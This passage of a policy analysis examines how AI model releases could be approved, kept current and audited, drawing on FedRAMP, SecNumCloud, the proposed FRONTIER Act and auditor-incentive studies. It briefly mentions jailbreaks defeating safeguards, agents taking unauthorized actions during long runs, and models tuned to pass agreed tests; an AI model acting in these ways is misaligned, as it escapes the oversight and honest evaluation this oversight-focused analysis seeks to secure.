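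OpenAI wants mandatory national rules that depend on a model's capability, so they could cover the start-up that the FRONTIER Act puts in its lightest category. But a capability threshold only determines which models the rules cover. Congress would still have to decide who could refuse a release and on what evidence.

### How the arrangements compare

The four arrangements with the clearest public record differ on almost every point that would matter to a developer waiting for an answer.

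| | Project Glasswing | Executive Order 14409 | June export controls | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is approval needed before release? | Only the developer's own | Not on paper | No, the order came after release | No |
| Who has the burden of proof? | No legal rule | No published rule | In practice, Anthropic had to satisfy the government | The secretary of commerce, at the hearing |
| What if the reviewer is late? | Wider access waits for the developer | The developer may go ahead, on paper | The models stay off until the department acts | A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most |
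| Can permission be partial? | Yes, by organization | Yes, trusted partners can go first | Yes, vetted users went first | Yes, by user, purpose, channel or safeguard |
| Is there an appeal? | No regulator to appeal to | No published procedure | Possibly in court, but Anthropic did not sue | A hearing, then a court after a final order |

Project Glasswing had a tier of permission, because a vetted company could use a model that the public could not. The June exemption for Mythos 5 and the preview of GPT-5.6 did too. The executive order also has two steps, since trusted partners can get a model before the public does. But none of these cases had a public rule stating what evidence would move a model to the next step.

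The FRONTIER Act has published rules, but its three categories determine a developer's duties, not what it may release. A very large developer has more duties than a small one but may release the same things. Emergency orders can set finely graded permissions, but only after the secretary finds that a catastrophe is imminent. Nobody in the United States has yet combined a public standard with graded permissions for AI, as FedRAMP's rules and agencies' authorizations together do for cloud services.

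### The case for approval before release

The best reason to require approval before release is that some releases cannot be undone. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer publish its report on a model at the same time as the model. If the developer also publishes the weights, thousands of people may have copies before an official finishes reading the report. An emergency order could stop the developer from distributing more copies, but it could not retrieve those already downloaded.

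Opponents can reply that most frontier models are not released in this way. Anthropic shut off two hosted models on the day the government ordered it to, so a regulator can often correct a mistake after release. That is a good argument for treating hosted access more leniently, but a shutdown can't prevent harm that happens before anybody notices a problem. For example, a user who has already received instructions for a weapon still has them after the model goes offline.

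Approval in advance can also be less disruptive. In June, businesses around the world lost a tool they had already started to use. If officials had tested Fable's safeguards more thoroughly and asked for changes first, customers would have waited longer for the launch instead of suddenly losing the tool. But Anthropic had given the government a preview, and the reports of jailbreaks still came later. Prior approval would therefore reduce the number of suspensions but not end them, and a regulator would also need emergency powers.

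The two approaches differ most when the evidence is unclear, which is common because a model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. Suppose a regulator reviews 20 models in a year. Tests clear 14, show that one is dangerous, and leave five in doubt. Under prior approval, those five wait. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developers can release them because the secretary lacks the evidence for an order. If one of the five is dangerous, prior approval delays four harmless models to stop it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the damage from one bad release compares with the harm from four delays. The delays seem justified for published weights that might be useful for biological weapons, but probably not for a hosted model that might write slightly better phishing emails.

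### Delay

A review takes up a larger share of a model's useful life than of a data center's. If a developer replaces a model after six months, a 30-day review takes a sixth of that time and a 90-day review takes half. FedRAMP approvals took more than a year on average in 2024, so at that pace the model would be out of date before anyone could use it. Delay can also reduce safety, because defenders have to wait for a model that could help them fix their software.

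One answer is to allow limited use during the review. GPT-5.6 went to selected partners on June 26, and the reported approval for everyone else came 12 days later. A law could also set a deadline and specify what happens if the reviewer misses it. Automatic approval would encourage developers to submit confusing evidence and wait, while automatic refusal would let an understaffed office block a model by doing nothing. A graded scheme could use both rules, approving hosted access for vetted partners by default and refusing publication of dangerous weights by default. Refusal by default would be fair only if Congress paid for enough reviewers.

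### Secret criteria

Critics of the executive order object that developers and the public can't see how the review works. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the complaint that most staff at AI companies don't have the security clearances needed to read classified details. Developers can't design a model to stay below a threshold they don't know, and a company that fails the review can't easily tell whether officials treated its competitors the same way.

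The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret. If it published them, developers could train their models on the answers, and attackers might learn about flaws that nobody had fixed. But these reasons don't justify hiding the whole procedure. A driving examiner can keep the route secret and still publish what counts as a failure. The government could likewise publish which abilities it tests, how it reaches a decision, how long that takes and how to challenge the result.

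### Political discretion

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a later administration will use any regulatory choke point as a political tool. It prefers voluntary testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024. The Center for American Progress has a similar worry about the present administration, and imagines officials secretly giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election while refusing the other's. It also notes that the Defense Department was fighting Anthropic in court over a separate matter when the Commerce Department suspended the company's models. Without published criteria, officials could not easily rule out spite as a motive for the suspension, though the timing doesn't show that it was one.

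The events of June weaken the argument that avoiding a licensing law keeps politics out of release decisions. The United States had no such law, and the government still stopped one release and limited another. A statute could at least require written reasons, deadlines and a hearing. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and access to the courts, and possibly to let Congress overrule the president. If courts treated models or their answers as protected speech, the Constitution might also require clear standards and prompt decisions, and put the burden of proof on the government.

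Such safeguards would reduce political discretion without removing it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce, a political appointee, must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but may ignore the advice. Officials would also use a power to approve every release far more often than an emergency power, which would give them more chances to abuse it. A narrower law could require approval only for published weights and for hosted models above a high danger rating. An independent assessor would report on the evidence, and the deciding official would have to explain publicly any departure from the assessor's findings.

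## Keeping a permission valid when the model changes

A certificate describes a service as it was when an assessor examined it. Cloud schemes keep certificates current by limiting the age of the evidence, requiring regular reports and sorting changes by size. An AI scheme would need similar rules, but a developer can replace a model several times before an assessor finishes examining one version. A model can also become more dangerous even if nobody changes it.

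### How FedRAMP keeps evidence fresh

FedRAMP asks providers applying for Class B, C or D for their own checks from the past seven days and an independent assessment from the past three months. An assessor can refresh an older assessment, up to nine months old, by reviewing only what has changed since.

Suppose an assessor finished examining the benefits agency's case-management service on January 10, but the provider did not apply until June 1. The assessment is too old to use as it stands. If the provider replaced its login system in March, the assessor can examine the new system and skip the backups, which have not changed. If the provider waits until November to apply, it has to pay for a full assessment.

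FedRAMP requires certified providers to report every three months on the changes they have made and those they expect to make over at least the next three months. If a provider's description of a security measure goes out of date, the provider must treat this as a vulnerability and fix it like any other. FedRAMP warns that providers that neglect this continuing work will lose their certification.

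A provider that wants to change class in either direction must apply for a new certification. To move up, it must already meet every requirement of the higher class. FedRAMP recommends 120 days' notice before a downgrade or a cancellation.

### Which changes need notice

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes to a certified service into types:

| Type of change | What the provider must do | Example |
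|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Nothing formal | Routine security patches |
| Adaptive | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing | Replacing a database with a similar one |
| Transformative | Announce initial plans 30 business days ahead and final plans 10 business days ahead, then report within 5 business days of finishing | Moving large amounts of federal data to another data center |
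| Change of class | Get a new assessment | Moving from Class B to Class C |

In an emergency, a provider can make even a transformative change first and supply the notices and assessment afterwards. An AI scheme should copy this exception so that developers can block a working jailbreak without waiting six weeks.

The provider decides how to classify each change and keeps records that FedRAMP can ask to see. The rules used to require 30 days' notice before any significant change, but Davis Wright Tremaine explains that they now require advance notice only for transformative ones. Providers can therefore improve their services faster, but agencies learn about most changes after they happen.

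FedRAMP classifies changes to AI services by how they affect federal data. Adding a model to an approved service is an adaptive change if it does not expose agencies' data to new services, while training a model on that data would be transformative. OpenAI's certified service offered GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Under these rules, OpenAI could apparently add GPT-6 Astra, which it rates "Critical" for cyber capability, and tell agencies up to two weeks later. That is reasonable for a scheme that protects customers' files, because the files may be just as safe with either model. But a scheme meant to prevent misuse would have to treat the same change as one of the most serious a developer could make.

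### SecNumCloud's three-year term

SecNumCloud qualifications last longer, but ANSSI can review them at any time. ANSSI's *Processus de qualification d'un service* (2017) requires the applicant to report incidents without delay, along with changes of owner and any loss of staff with essential skills. ANSSI also considers complaints from third parties and advances in the state of the art. It can order a check at any time if it gives written notice.

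According to LSTI's *What is the SecNumCloud Qualification?*, the yearly surveillance audits look at changes to the service. ANSSI's *Portées de qualification des services* (2019) estimates how much work they take:

| Type of evaluation | Share of the initial work | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | All | 34 to 60 |
| Yearly surveillance | One third | About 11 to 20 |
| Renewal after three years | Two thirds | About 23 to 40 |

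These savings are possible because much of a cloud service stays the same from year to year. For example, a software update rarely requires a second full inspection of a data center's walls and locks.

### What changes a model's risk

A deployed model's risk can rise for at least six reasons:

| Change | Why the risk could rise |
|---|---|
| New weights | Further training can add abilities or weaken refusals |
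| Fine-tuning by customers | A customer may train away safeguards, deliberately or by accident |
| New tools | A model that could only describe an attack may now be able to carry it out |
| Longer autonomous runs | The model has more chances to do harm before a person looks |
| Altered safeguards | A looser filter lets through more dangerous requests |
| New attack methods | Someone finds a jailbreak that works on the model already in use |

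Longer runs can matter a great deal even if the weights stay the same. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something unauthorized at each step, and that the steps are independent. Over a run of 100 steps, the chance of at least one such action is about 1%. Over 5,000 steps, it is:

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

A developer could turn the shorter run into the longer one by changing a single setting, and an assessor who compared only the weights would find no difference.

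The developer makes most of the changes in the table and could report them. But a new attack method may come from someone outside the company, and the developer may not hear of it until people are using it. Rules that require a new assessment only when the developer changes something would not cover it. A permission also needs a rule for reassessment when new information appears, like ANSSI's attention to the state of the art.

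### The FRONTIER Act's deadlines

The FRONTIER Act, the bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, has both kinds of rule. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, where the change makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are releasing the weights, adding a feature and letting customers fine-tune the model in a new way. The developer would have to publish a report on the modified model before or when deploying it.

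The definition is somewhat circular, because a change counts only if it calls for a new assessment. The developer would first decide whether it does, following a procedure in its own safety framework if it is large enough to need one. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after the Act passed to issue criteria. Those criteria should cover what happens when a developer retrains a model but offers it in the same way as before. The developer would need to publish a report if the retrained model counted as new, but it might argue that the model was only an update.

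A very large developer's licensed assessor (the IVO) would report every six months. Between reports, the Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after a substantial modification, but the Act would not automatically require one.

The IVO would also have to send a supplemental report if new information, new abilities or changes to a model meant that an earlier favorable finding no longer held. Suppose an IVO concludes that a new jailbreak has defeated safeguards it had judged adequate. If everyone takes the full time allowed, the process looks like this:

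| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO reaches its conclusion |
| 7 | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary |
| 14 | The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do |
| 21 | The IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough |
| 28 | The developer sends the Under Secretary its response and the IVO's opinion |

The developer could keep offering the model throughout, unless the secretary of commerce issued an emergency order. The seven days would also start only when the IVO reached its conclusion, so an IVO that spent a month investigating the jailbreak would still meet the deadline. Even so, the Act deals with changes in outside knowledge better than FedRAMP's change rules do, because the duty to report applies even if the developer has changed nothing.

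### When new versions outrun the assessor

Suppose an assessment takes six weeks and the developer releases a new version every two. The assessor starts on version 1 the day it comes out. Versions 2 and 3 follow in weeks 2 and 4, and version 4 comes out in week 6, just as the report on version 1 arrives. In general:

newer versions when the report arrives = length of the assessment ÷ time between releases

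Here that is 6 ÷ 2 = 3. If the assessor then starts on version 4, its report will arrive in week 12, when the developer releases version 7. Nobody will have assessed versions 2, 3, 5 or 6. With reports every six months, the developer could release about 13 versions between reports.

Requiring approval before each release would close this gap, but the developer would have to either slow down to one release every six weeks or have three assessments under way at once. Running three at once would maintain its pace, but each version would still reach customers six weeks late, and the work would need three times as many assessors, who are already scarce.

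*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI joined Anthropic that month in pledging to slow development, and that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. But a regulator could not rely on voluntary pledges to give its assessors enough time.

### Ways to keep up

One option is to review only the changes, as FedRAMP and ANSSI allow. If this took a third as long as a full assessment, as ANSSI's surveillance audits do, it would take two weeks and just keep pace with the developer in the example. Reviewing new weights this way would probably save less time, though. Replacing a cloud service's login system doesn't alter its backups, but training a model to write better spreadsheets might also make it worse at refusing dangerous requests. The assessor would have to repeat all the tests of abilities and safeguards, and would save time mainly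 on matters outside the model, such as data center security.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the regulator lets a developer release an update without a full assessment if jailbreaks succeed at most 10% more often than they did against the previous version. After 13 updates, the success rate could be almost three and a half times what it was at the start (1.1¹³ ≈ 3.45), even though every update passed. The assessor should therefore compare each update with the last version that had a full assessment. A time limit like FedRAMP's nine months would then force a new full assessment from time to time.

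Certifying the developer's process avoids much of this work. The FRONTIER Act mostly takes this approach, because an IVO would assess a developer's framework and practices rather than approve each model. A finding that the developer tests every version thoroughly and holds back the bad ones doesn't expire when version 5 replaces version 4. But even a good process sometimes fails. If it let through a dangerous version 2% of the time, a developer with 26 releases a year would have a 41% chance of releasing at least one that year. Process certification therefore suits models whose failures a developer can correct after release, but it is a poor basis for permission to publish weights, because the developer can't take them back after a mistake.

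A regulator could also approve a range of changes in advance. For example, a permission might let a developer update a hosted model freely as long as:

- its scores on agreed cyber and biological tests stay below set limits
- agents run for no more than eight hours without a person checking their work
- the model uses only tools on an approved list
- jailbreaks succeed no more often than they did against the version that had the last full assessment

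The developer could release an update within these limits at once and report it afterwards, as a cloud provider does with an adaptive change. Any other update would need a new assessment. This works well for things an assessor can count, such as hours and tools, but less well for new weights, because the limits cover only the dangers the regulator thought to test for. The developer could also train its model to do well on the agreed tests, so the assessor should keep some tests secret and run them on versions chosen at random.

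For a hosted model, it is probably best to approve a range of changes and regularly audit the process behind them. The audits would check that the developer runs the tests and reports the results honestly. A full assessment would still be due after a fixed period, or sooner if a version exceeded a limit.

### Withdrawing a permission that people rely on

Once customers depend on a service, withdrawing its certificate can hurt them more than the provider. The prospect of that harm makes officials reluctant to act, as when FedRAMP certified GCC High partly because agencies already used it. ANSSI has a way to withdraw its approval gradually, by giving each service a color:

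| Color | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | ANSSI recommends the service for new projects |
| Orange | Existing users can continue, but ANSSI no longer recommends it for new projects |
| Red | Users should start to move off the service |
| Black | The service is no longer qualified |

Orange and red services are still qualified, so an organization that must by law use a qualified service has time to find another one. Before ANSSI withdraws a qualification, it must give the applicant at least a month to respond. It can also narrow the qualification's scope or add conditions instead of withdrawing it. FedRAMP is also phasing out its older Rev5 certifications gradually, and existing ones will stay active until at least the end of 2028.

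This suits a provider that is slowly losing its ability to do the work. It would be far too slow for a jailbreak that lets users get help with a pathogen. The attacker may already be a customer, so letting existing users stay would protect the attacker as well as the hospital. But a very short deadline leaves customers no time to prepare, as happened in June 2026, when Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with an order about Fable 5.

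A regulator could often avoid both extremes by withdrawing only part of a permission, such as the right to run agents. It could also require developers to keep the last fully assessed version of a hosted model available, so customers could go back to it if a new version proved dangerous. In the two-week example, that version would be at least three releases old, which is inconvenient but better than having no fallback. The fallback would not help if the same jailbreak worked on both versions.

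Developers might also try to escape a withdrawal by releasing a slightly altered model under a new name. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would normally cover modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned, compressed and merged ones. It would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the banned model's outputs. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but not an unconnected person who had already downloaded the weights.

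## Tier-shopping and other ways to get a permission too cheaply

A developer that releases a banned model under a new name is trying to escape a decision that went against it. It would usually do better to arrange an easy decision in the first place. Tier-shopping takes at least four forms, depending on what the applicant gets to choose:

| The applicant's choice | Cloud example | AI counterpart |
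|---|---|---|
| Tier | An agency rates files with hidden addresses as Moderate so that it can use a cheaper service | A developer tests its model with poor tools and reports that it can't do the tasks that would put it in a higher tier |
| Boundary | A provider leaves out a login system that can open government mailboxes | A developer has its chat service assessed, but not the agents that run on the same model |
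| Assessor | A provider hires a firm that writes quick, favorable reports | A developer hires an assessor that spends days, not months, attacking the safeguards |
| Jurisdiction | A provider seeks recognition from the EU government with the least demanding reviewers | A developer publishes weights through a company in a country that doesn't test models |

Some of these choices are harmless. A cloud provider may apply for FedRAMP's Class B because its customers need nothing more, and a company can reasonably leave a truly separate system out of an assessment. Such a choice is a problem when it reduces scrutiny without reducing risk.

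### When claiming a lower tier pays

Suppose a developer would save $20 million by claiming a lower tier, because it would need fewer tests and could launch sooner. If the regulator finds out, the penalty is $100 million. A developer that cares only about money gains from the false claim when:

saving > chance of detection × penalty

The claim gains the developer $20 million but loses it $100 million if detected, so it pays on average when the chance of detection is below 20%. At a 10% chance, the developer comes out $10 million ahead on average.

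To detect a false claim, the regulator has to recheck the case and recognize the problem. If it rechecks one permission in five, and a recheck exposes a false claim 80% of the time, the chance of detection is 16%. Cheating still earns $4 million on average. To make it unprofitable, the regulator could recheck more than a quarter of permissions or raise the penalty above $125 million.

Fines don't always deter cheating. If certifying at the higher tier would delay a launch long enough to lose $150 million in sales, a $100 million fine wouldn't deter the developer even if detection were certain. Suspending the permission might, because the developer would lose the sales that made cheating worthwhile.

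Very large penalties also punish honest mistakes. Tests can miss an ability, so a careful developer may put its model in the wrong tier. A regulator should save the heaviest penalties for developers that hid results or weakened their tests on purpose. It should also let developers ask for a ruling on their model's tier before launch.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would close some simple routes to a lower tier. A developer couldn't stay under the threshold of 10²⁶ operations by splitting a training run into two stages of 6 × 10²⁵, because the Act adds later training to the original run. Moving revenue into a sister company wouldn't help either, because affiliates' revenue counts too. But letting outsiders use a model doesn't count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so a developer might delay the public report due at deployment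 by describing a preview for thousands of customers as an evaluation.

A very large developer that failed to hire a licensed assessor would be easy to catch, and the Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day. A developer that ran weak tests would be harder to punish. The Act bars developers from knowingly making false statements in reports on their models, but it protects statements made reasonably and in good faith, so the government would have to find out what the company's staff knew.

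### Leaving the risky part outside the boundary

An assessment with a narrow boundary can mislead people even if every statement in it is true. CISPE's *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026), a statement from a European association of cloud providers, describes this problem in the EU's proposed sovereignty levels. A European reseller could hold the contract with a ministry, meet every condition for level 3, and still include services from a foreign-controlled subcontractor, as long as the subcontractor had no direct access to sensitive data. The ministry would then be buying a level 3 service supplied in part by a company that could not have qualified for level 3 itself.

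CISPE promotes its own framework for rating sovereignty, so it has an interest in showing that the official one is weak. Using a foreign supplier isn't always an abuse. S3NS, for example, runs Google's software under French control. The gap matters most if the subcontractor can interrupt the service, because a foreign government could then stop the ministry's work through the subcontractor, even if the subcontractor had never seen the ministry's files.

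The association also complains that the proposal doesn't make clear whether auditors would examine companies or individual services. If a company earned level 3 with its best service and used the label for all its services, buyers would learn nothing about the rest.

A similar gap could open in AI if a small firm built a homework tutor on a frontier model rented from a developer. The firm might apply for permission for a low-risk educational product, and the assessor might check only the tutor's website and filters. But if students can get the tutor to answer other questions, it offers much of what the underlying model can do. A boundary rule like FedRAMP's would extend the assessment to any model whose behavior affects the product. Since the firm probably couldn't test the model, the regulator could accept the developer's permission for it as evidence, provided the tutor stayed within that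 permission's limits on users, tools and safeguards.

### Trying assessors until one says yes

Suppose each assessor would wrongly pass a deficient model 10% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. If the developer can try several assessors and keep the failures secret, the chance that at least one of five passes the model is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

| Assessors tried | Chance that a deficient model gets a pass |
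|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

Trying several assessors makes everyone's certificate less informative. Suppose 20 of 100 models are deficient and sound models always pass. If each developer gets one try, about 82 models pass, including two deficient ones (2%). If the developers of deficient models can each try five assessors, about 88 pass, including eight deficient ones (9%). A buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell which models needed more than one attempt.

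Real assessors probably make some of the same mistakes. If all five use similar tests, trying more of them helps the developer less than the table suggests. But if one of the five would pass half of all deficient models, the chance that at least one assessor passes a deficient model rises to 67%, and a developer that knew which assessor it was would go there first.

A developer that fails, fixes its safeguards and applies again isn't shopping, because the second assessor examines a safer model. To distinguish this from shopping, a regulator would need to know about the failed attempt and what changed afterwards.

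### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on how to stop assessors from pleasing their clients comes from a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

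Auditors already needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Despite these rules, both auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Even the average price was well below the cost of collecting and testing the samples, which suggests that auditors often skipped some of this work.

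The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system. Under this system:

- each plant got a randomly chosen auditor
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work
- independent engineers made unannounced repeat measurements of 20% of the readings, typically about 10 days later
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings

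Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. Such false reports were 80% less likely under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from hiring more honest firms. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely the readings vary.)

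The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeat checks are a weak incentive if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency brings auditors business. Higher pay does little if nobody checks the work, because a plant can still bribe the auditor. Random assignment isn't enough if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements.

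Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply in other sectors, and AI differs in at least two ways. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions with the same instruments, but two honest teams can disagree about whether a model's safeguards will hold. The Gujarat regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, so plants had good reason to clean up once the reports became accurate. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model despite a bad report, so better assessors might not change the developer's behavior as much.

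### Website seals and credit ratings

Certification can also attract the wrong applicants. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a TRUSTe seal to reassure visitors about privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal. Edelman judged their trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, whose programs visited websites, signed up with single-use email addresses to count the resulting junk mail, and installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware.

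| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A seal should make a rational visitor trust a site more only if:

chance that a trustworthy site has the seal > chance that an untrustworthy site has it

In this sample the chances were 0.17% and 0.38%, so the seal was a mild warning. The difference persisted when Edelman controlled for sites' popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

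The study has some weaknesses. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor penalized behavior that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending hundreds of emails a week. Edelman argues in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that most users would side with SiteAdvisor in such cases. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding and said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make at least one change first. But an assessor can reject some applicants and still attract unusually bad ones. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked only two certifications in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change.

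BBBOnLine's stricter privacy seal did better. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, though the sample is too small to firmly establish that they were better than average. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, had a backlog, and issued only 631 certificates before it closed the program to new applicants. The more informative seal therefore lost out to one that was easier to get. The same could happen in an AI scheme with competing assessors if the public doesn't know how their standards differ.

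Research on credit ratings shows a similar conflict of interest. Companies that issue debt usually pay for their own ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of loans or bonds. The agency's monitoring team judged these investments more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency had the expertise to give more accurate ratings, so more training for the client-facing team might not have solved the problem.

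### Doubts about SOC 2 reports

FedRAMP accepts SOC 2 reports for Class A, but in 2026 accountants and their customers had reason to worry about these reports. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that some accounting firms rely too heavily on software platforms that automate the work. The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, warned that different clients could receive identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. It told the accountants who review other firms' work that looking at one report is often not enough to reveal this. If reviewers see warning signs, such as an unreasonably fast audit, they may need to compare about five reports from different partners in the firm.

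The most serious allegations concern Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software. A former client writing as DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the company produced fake evidence and wrote conclusions for audit firms, which approved them without real scrutiny. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), the founders denied this and said the posts mixed fabricated claims with screenshots and data taken out of context. The accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways." An anonymous accusation and a business separation don't establish fraud, but a certification scheme should be able to detect fake evidence and auditors who approve conclusions written for them.

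FedRAMP has some protection against such problems. Its 2026 rules make the provider responsible for the accuracy of its whole application, including anything that an assessor or outside tool supplied. Assessors may no longer apply on a provider's behalf, because that had caused confusion about who was responsible. But even a genuine SOC 2 audit can produce a copied report. Reviewers could catch more copied reports by comparing those of different applicants, and an AI regulator could do the same if all the reports came to one office.

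### How the FRONTIER Act would choose and shield assessors

Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would hire its own licensed assessor, or IVO. The yearly compliance auditor could not accept pay that depended on the result, and neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The Act's sections on IVOs don't set the same limits on their pay or restrict how often a developer may switch between them. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could add such limits, because the Act calls for rules on IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest.

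A developer would find it hard to hide a bad report, since the IVO would have to send it to the government and the developer at the same time. A developer shopping for a lenient IVO would therefore do so before hiring one. Developers would have to publish redacted versions of their IVOs' reports, so a company looking for a new IVO could see which IVOs recommended the fewest changes.

If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, the IVO would be immune from lawsuits except those over death or serious physical injury that resulted from its willful misconduct. A company that lost $2 billion in property but had no injured staff couldn't sue it. Victims who could sue would have to prove the willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and they usually couldn't demand the IVO's internal documents until the court had ruled on any request to dismiss the case.

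Without this immunity, damages from one catastrophe could exceed everything a small assessor would ever earn, and insurers might refuse to cover them. Qualified groups, which are already too few, might then decline to apply for a license. But with it, an IVO that carelessly skipped an important test would not have to pay for the harm that followed. Edelman proposed making website certifiers liable for negligence in their worst mistakes. For IVOs, Congress could allow claims for gross negligence and cap the damages at several times the fee, which would encourage care without making the work uninsurable.

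A lenient IVO mainly risks losing its license if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected. Suppose an IVO's license is worth $50 million, and leniency wins it an extra client worth $5 million a year. Leniency then pays if the yearly chance of losing the license over that client is below 10%. The chance may be low because catastrophes are rare and an inadequate safeguard can go unnoticed for years. If only two or three IVOs existed, officials might also hesitate to close one, much as FedRAMP hesitated to refuse GCC High when agencies already depended on it.

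The exception for IVOs that had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy rewards frank reports, but it also gives them a reason to recommend everything they can think of. Developers and officials might then struggle to find the one recommendation that matters.

### Which remedies could work for AI

Random assignment would stop a developer from picking the most lenient IVO, though with three IVOs the developer would still have a one-in-three chance of getting that one. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year and short visits to similar plants, whereas an IVO may need months to learn how a developer works. A new draw every six months would waste much of that effort. A regulator could instead make each assignment last three years and let the developer object if it could show that the IVO had a conflict of interest or poor security.

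The government could pool fees by charging developers and paying the IVOs itself. It would need to base the fee on the work required. For example, 3,000 hours of skilled attack on a model's safeguards would cost $600,000 at $200 an hour. If developers and IVOs still negotiated their own prices, an offer to do the whole assessment for $100,000 would be a warning that the work might not be done properly, as low prices were for pollution reports in Gujarat.

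Under the Act, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, but the Act doesn't say how often this should happen or require a different assessor. If five developers each had two reports a year, rechecking a fifth of the reports would mean only two checks a year. Officials would learn more by having a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests in every report. They would have to keep the assessed version of the model available, because otherwise a difference in the results might only reflect an update.

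Paying assessors for accuracy would be harder to copy in AI certification. If assessors earned a bonus when their results agreed with a second team's, they would have a reason to use familiar tests and avoid unusual attacks that the second team might not try. A bonus for finding new weaknesses would avoid this, but could encourage assessors to exaggerate trivial ones. A flat fee seems safer until experts agree on how to score the work.

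Developers could also be required to register each assessment before it begins and report how it ended, even if they abandoned it. Registration would reveal the five attempts behind a lucky pass. In a related reform in 2008, the credit-rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to require payment upfront, which gave an agency less reason to promise a good rating to earn its fee. Registration should also cover paid trial runs, or developers would use those to shop around. But if every failed outside test became public, careful developers might order fewer tests. The rule should therefore apply only to assessors whose findings the developer might submit for a permission, so that companies can still hire others privately to find flaws.

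If a government could start with only one of these remedies, repeat checks would probably be the best choice. Random assignment does little when there are only one or two assessors, but a government testing center could start checking their work immediately.

### The case for letting developers choose

*Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposed that private regulators compete for clients. The government would license the regulators, set the outcomes they had to achieve, and check that they were achieving them. AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator. The FRONTIER Act's licensed IVOs have a lot in common with this idea.

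Competition could help with the shortage of assessors. A group with a faster way to test safeguards would have a reason to invest in it if better methods brought in more clients, whereas a group that was sure of a third of the market might not bother. Developers also know what expertise they need. A company whose main risk is biological may get a better assessment from a team of biologists than from hacking specialists assigned to it by chance.

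Letting developers choose their assessors could even favor strict ones if a failure would harm the developer's customers. A hospital that lets an agent read its patients' records has good reason to prefer a model from a developer with a demanding assessor. This incentive is much weaker when the risk is a pandemic, which would mostly harm people who never bought the model.

The proposal therefore depends on the government noticing that a private regulator is doing badly before its clients cause a disaster. This would be fairly easy for common harms. If agents supervised by one regulator deleted customers' files five times as often as those supervised by another, the government would soon see the difference. But for catastrophic risks, a strict regulator and a careless one might both have a perfect record for ten years. Letting developers choose their regulator is then safe only if the government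 tests the regulators' work directly, which requires many of the experts that the market was supposed to supply.

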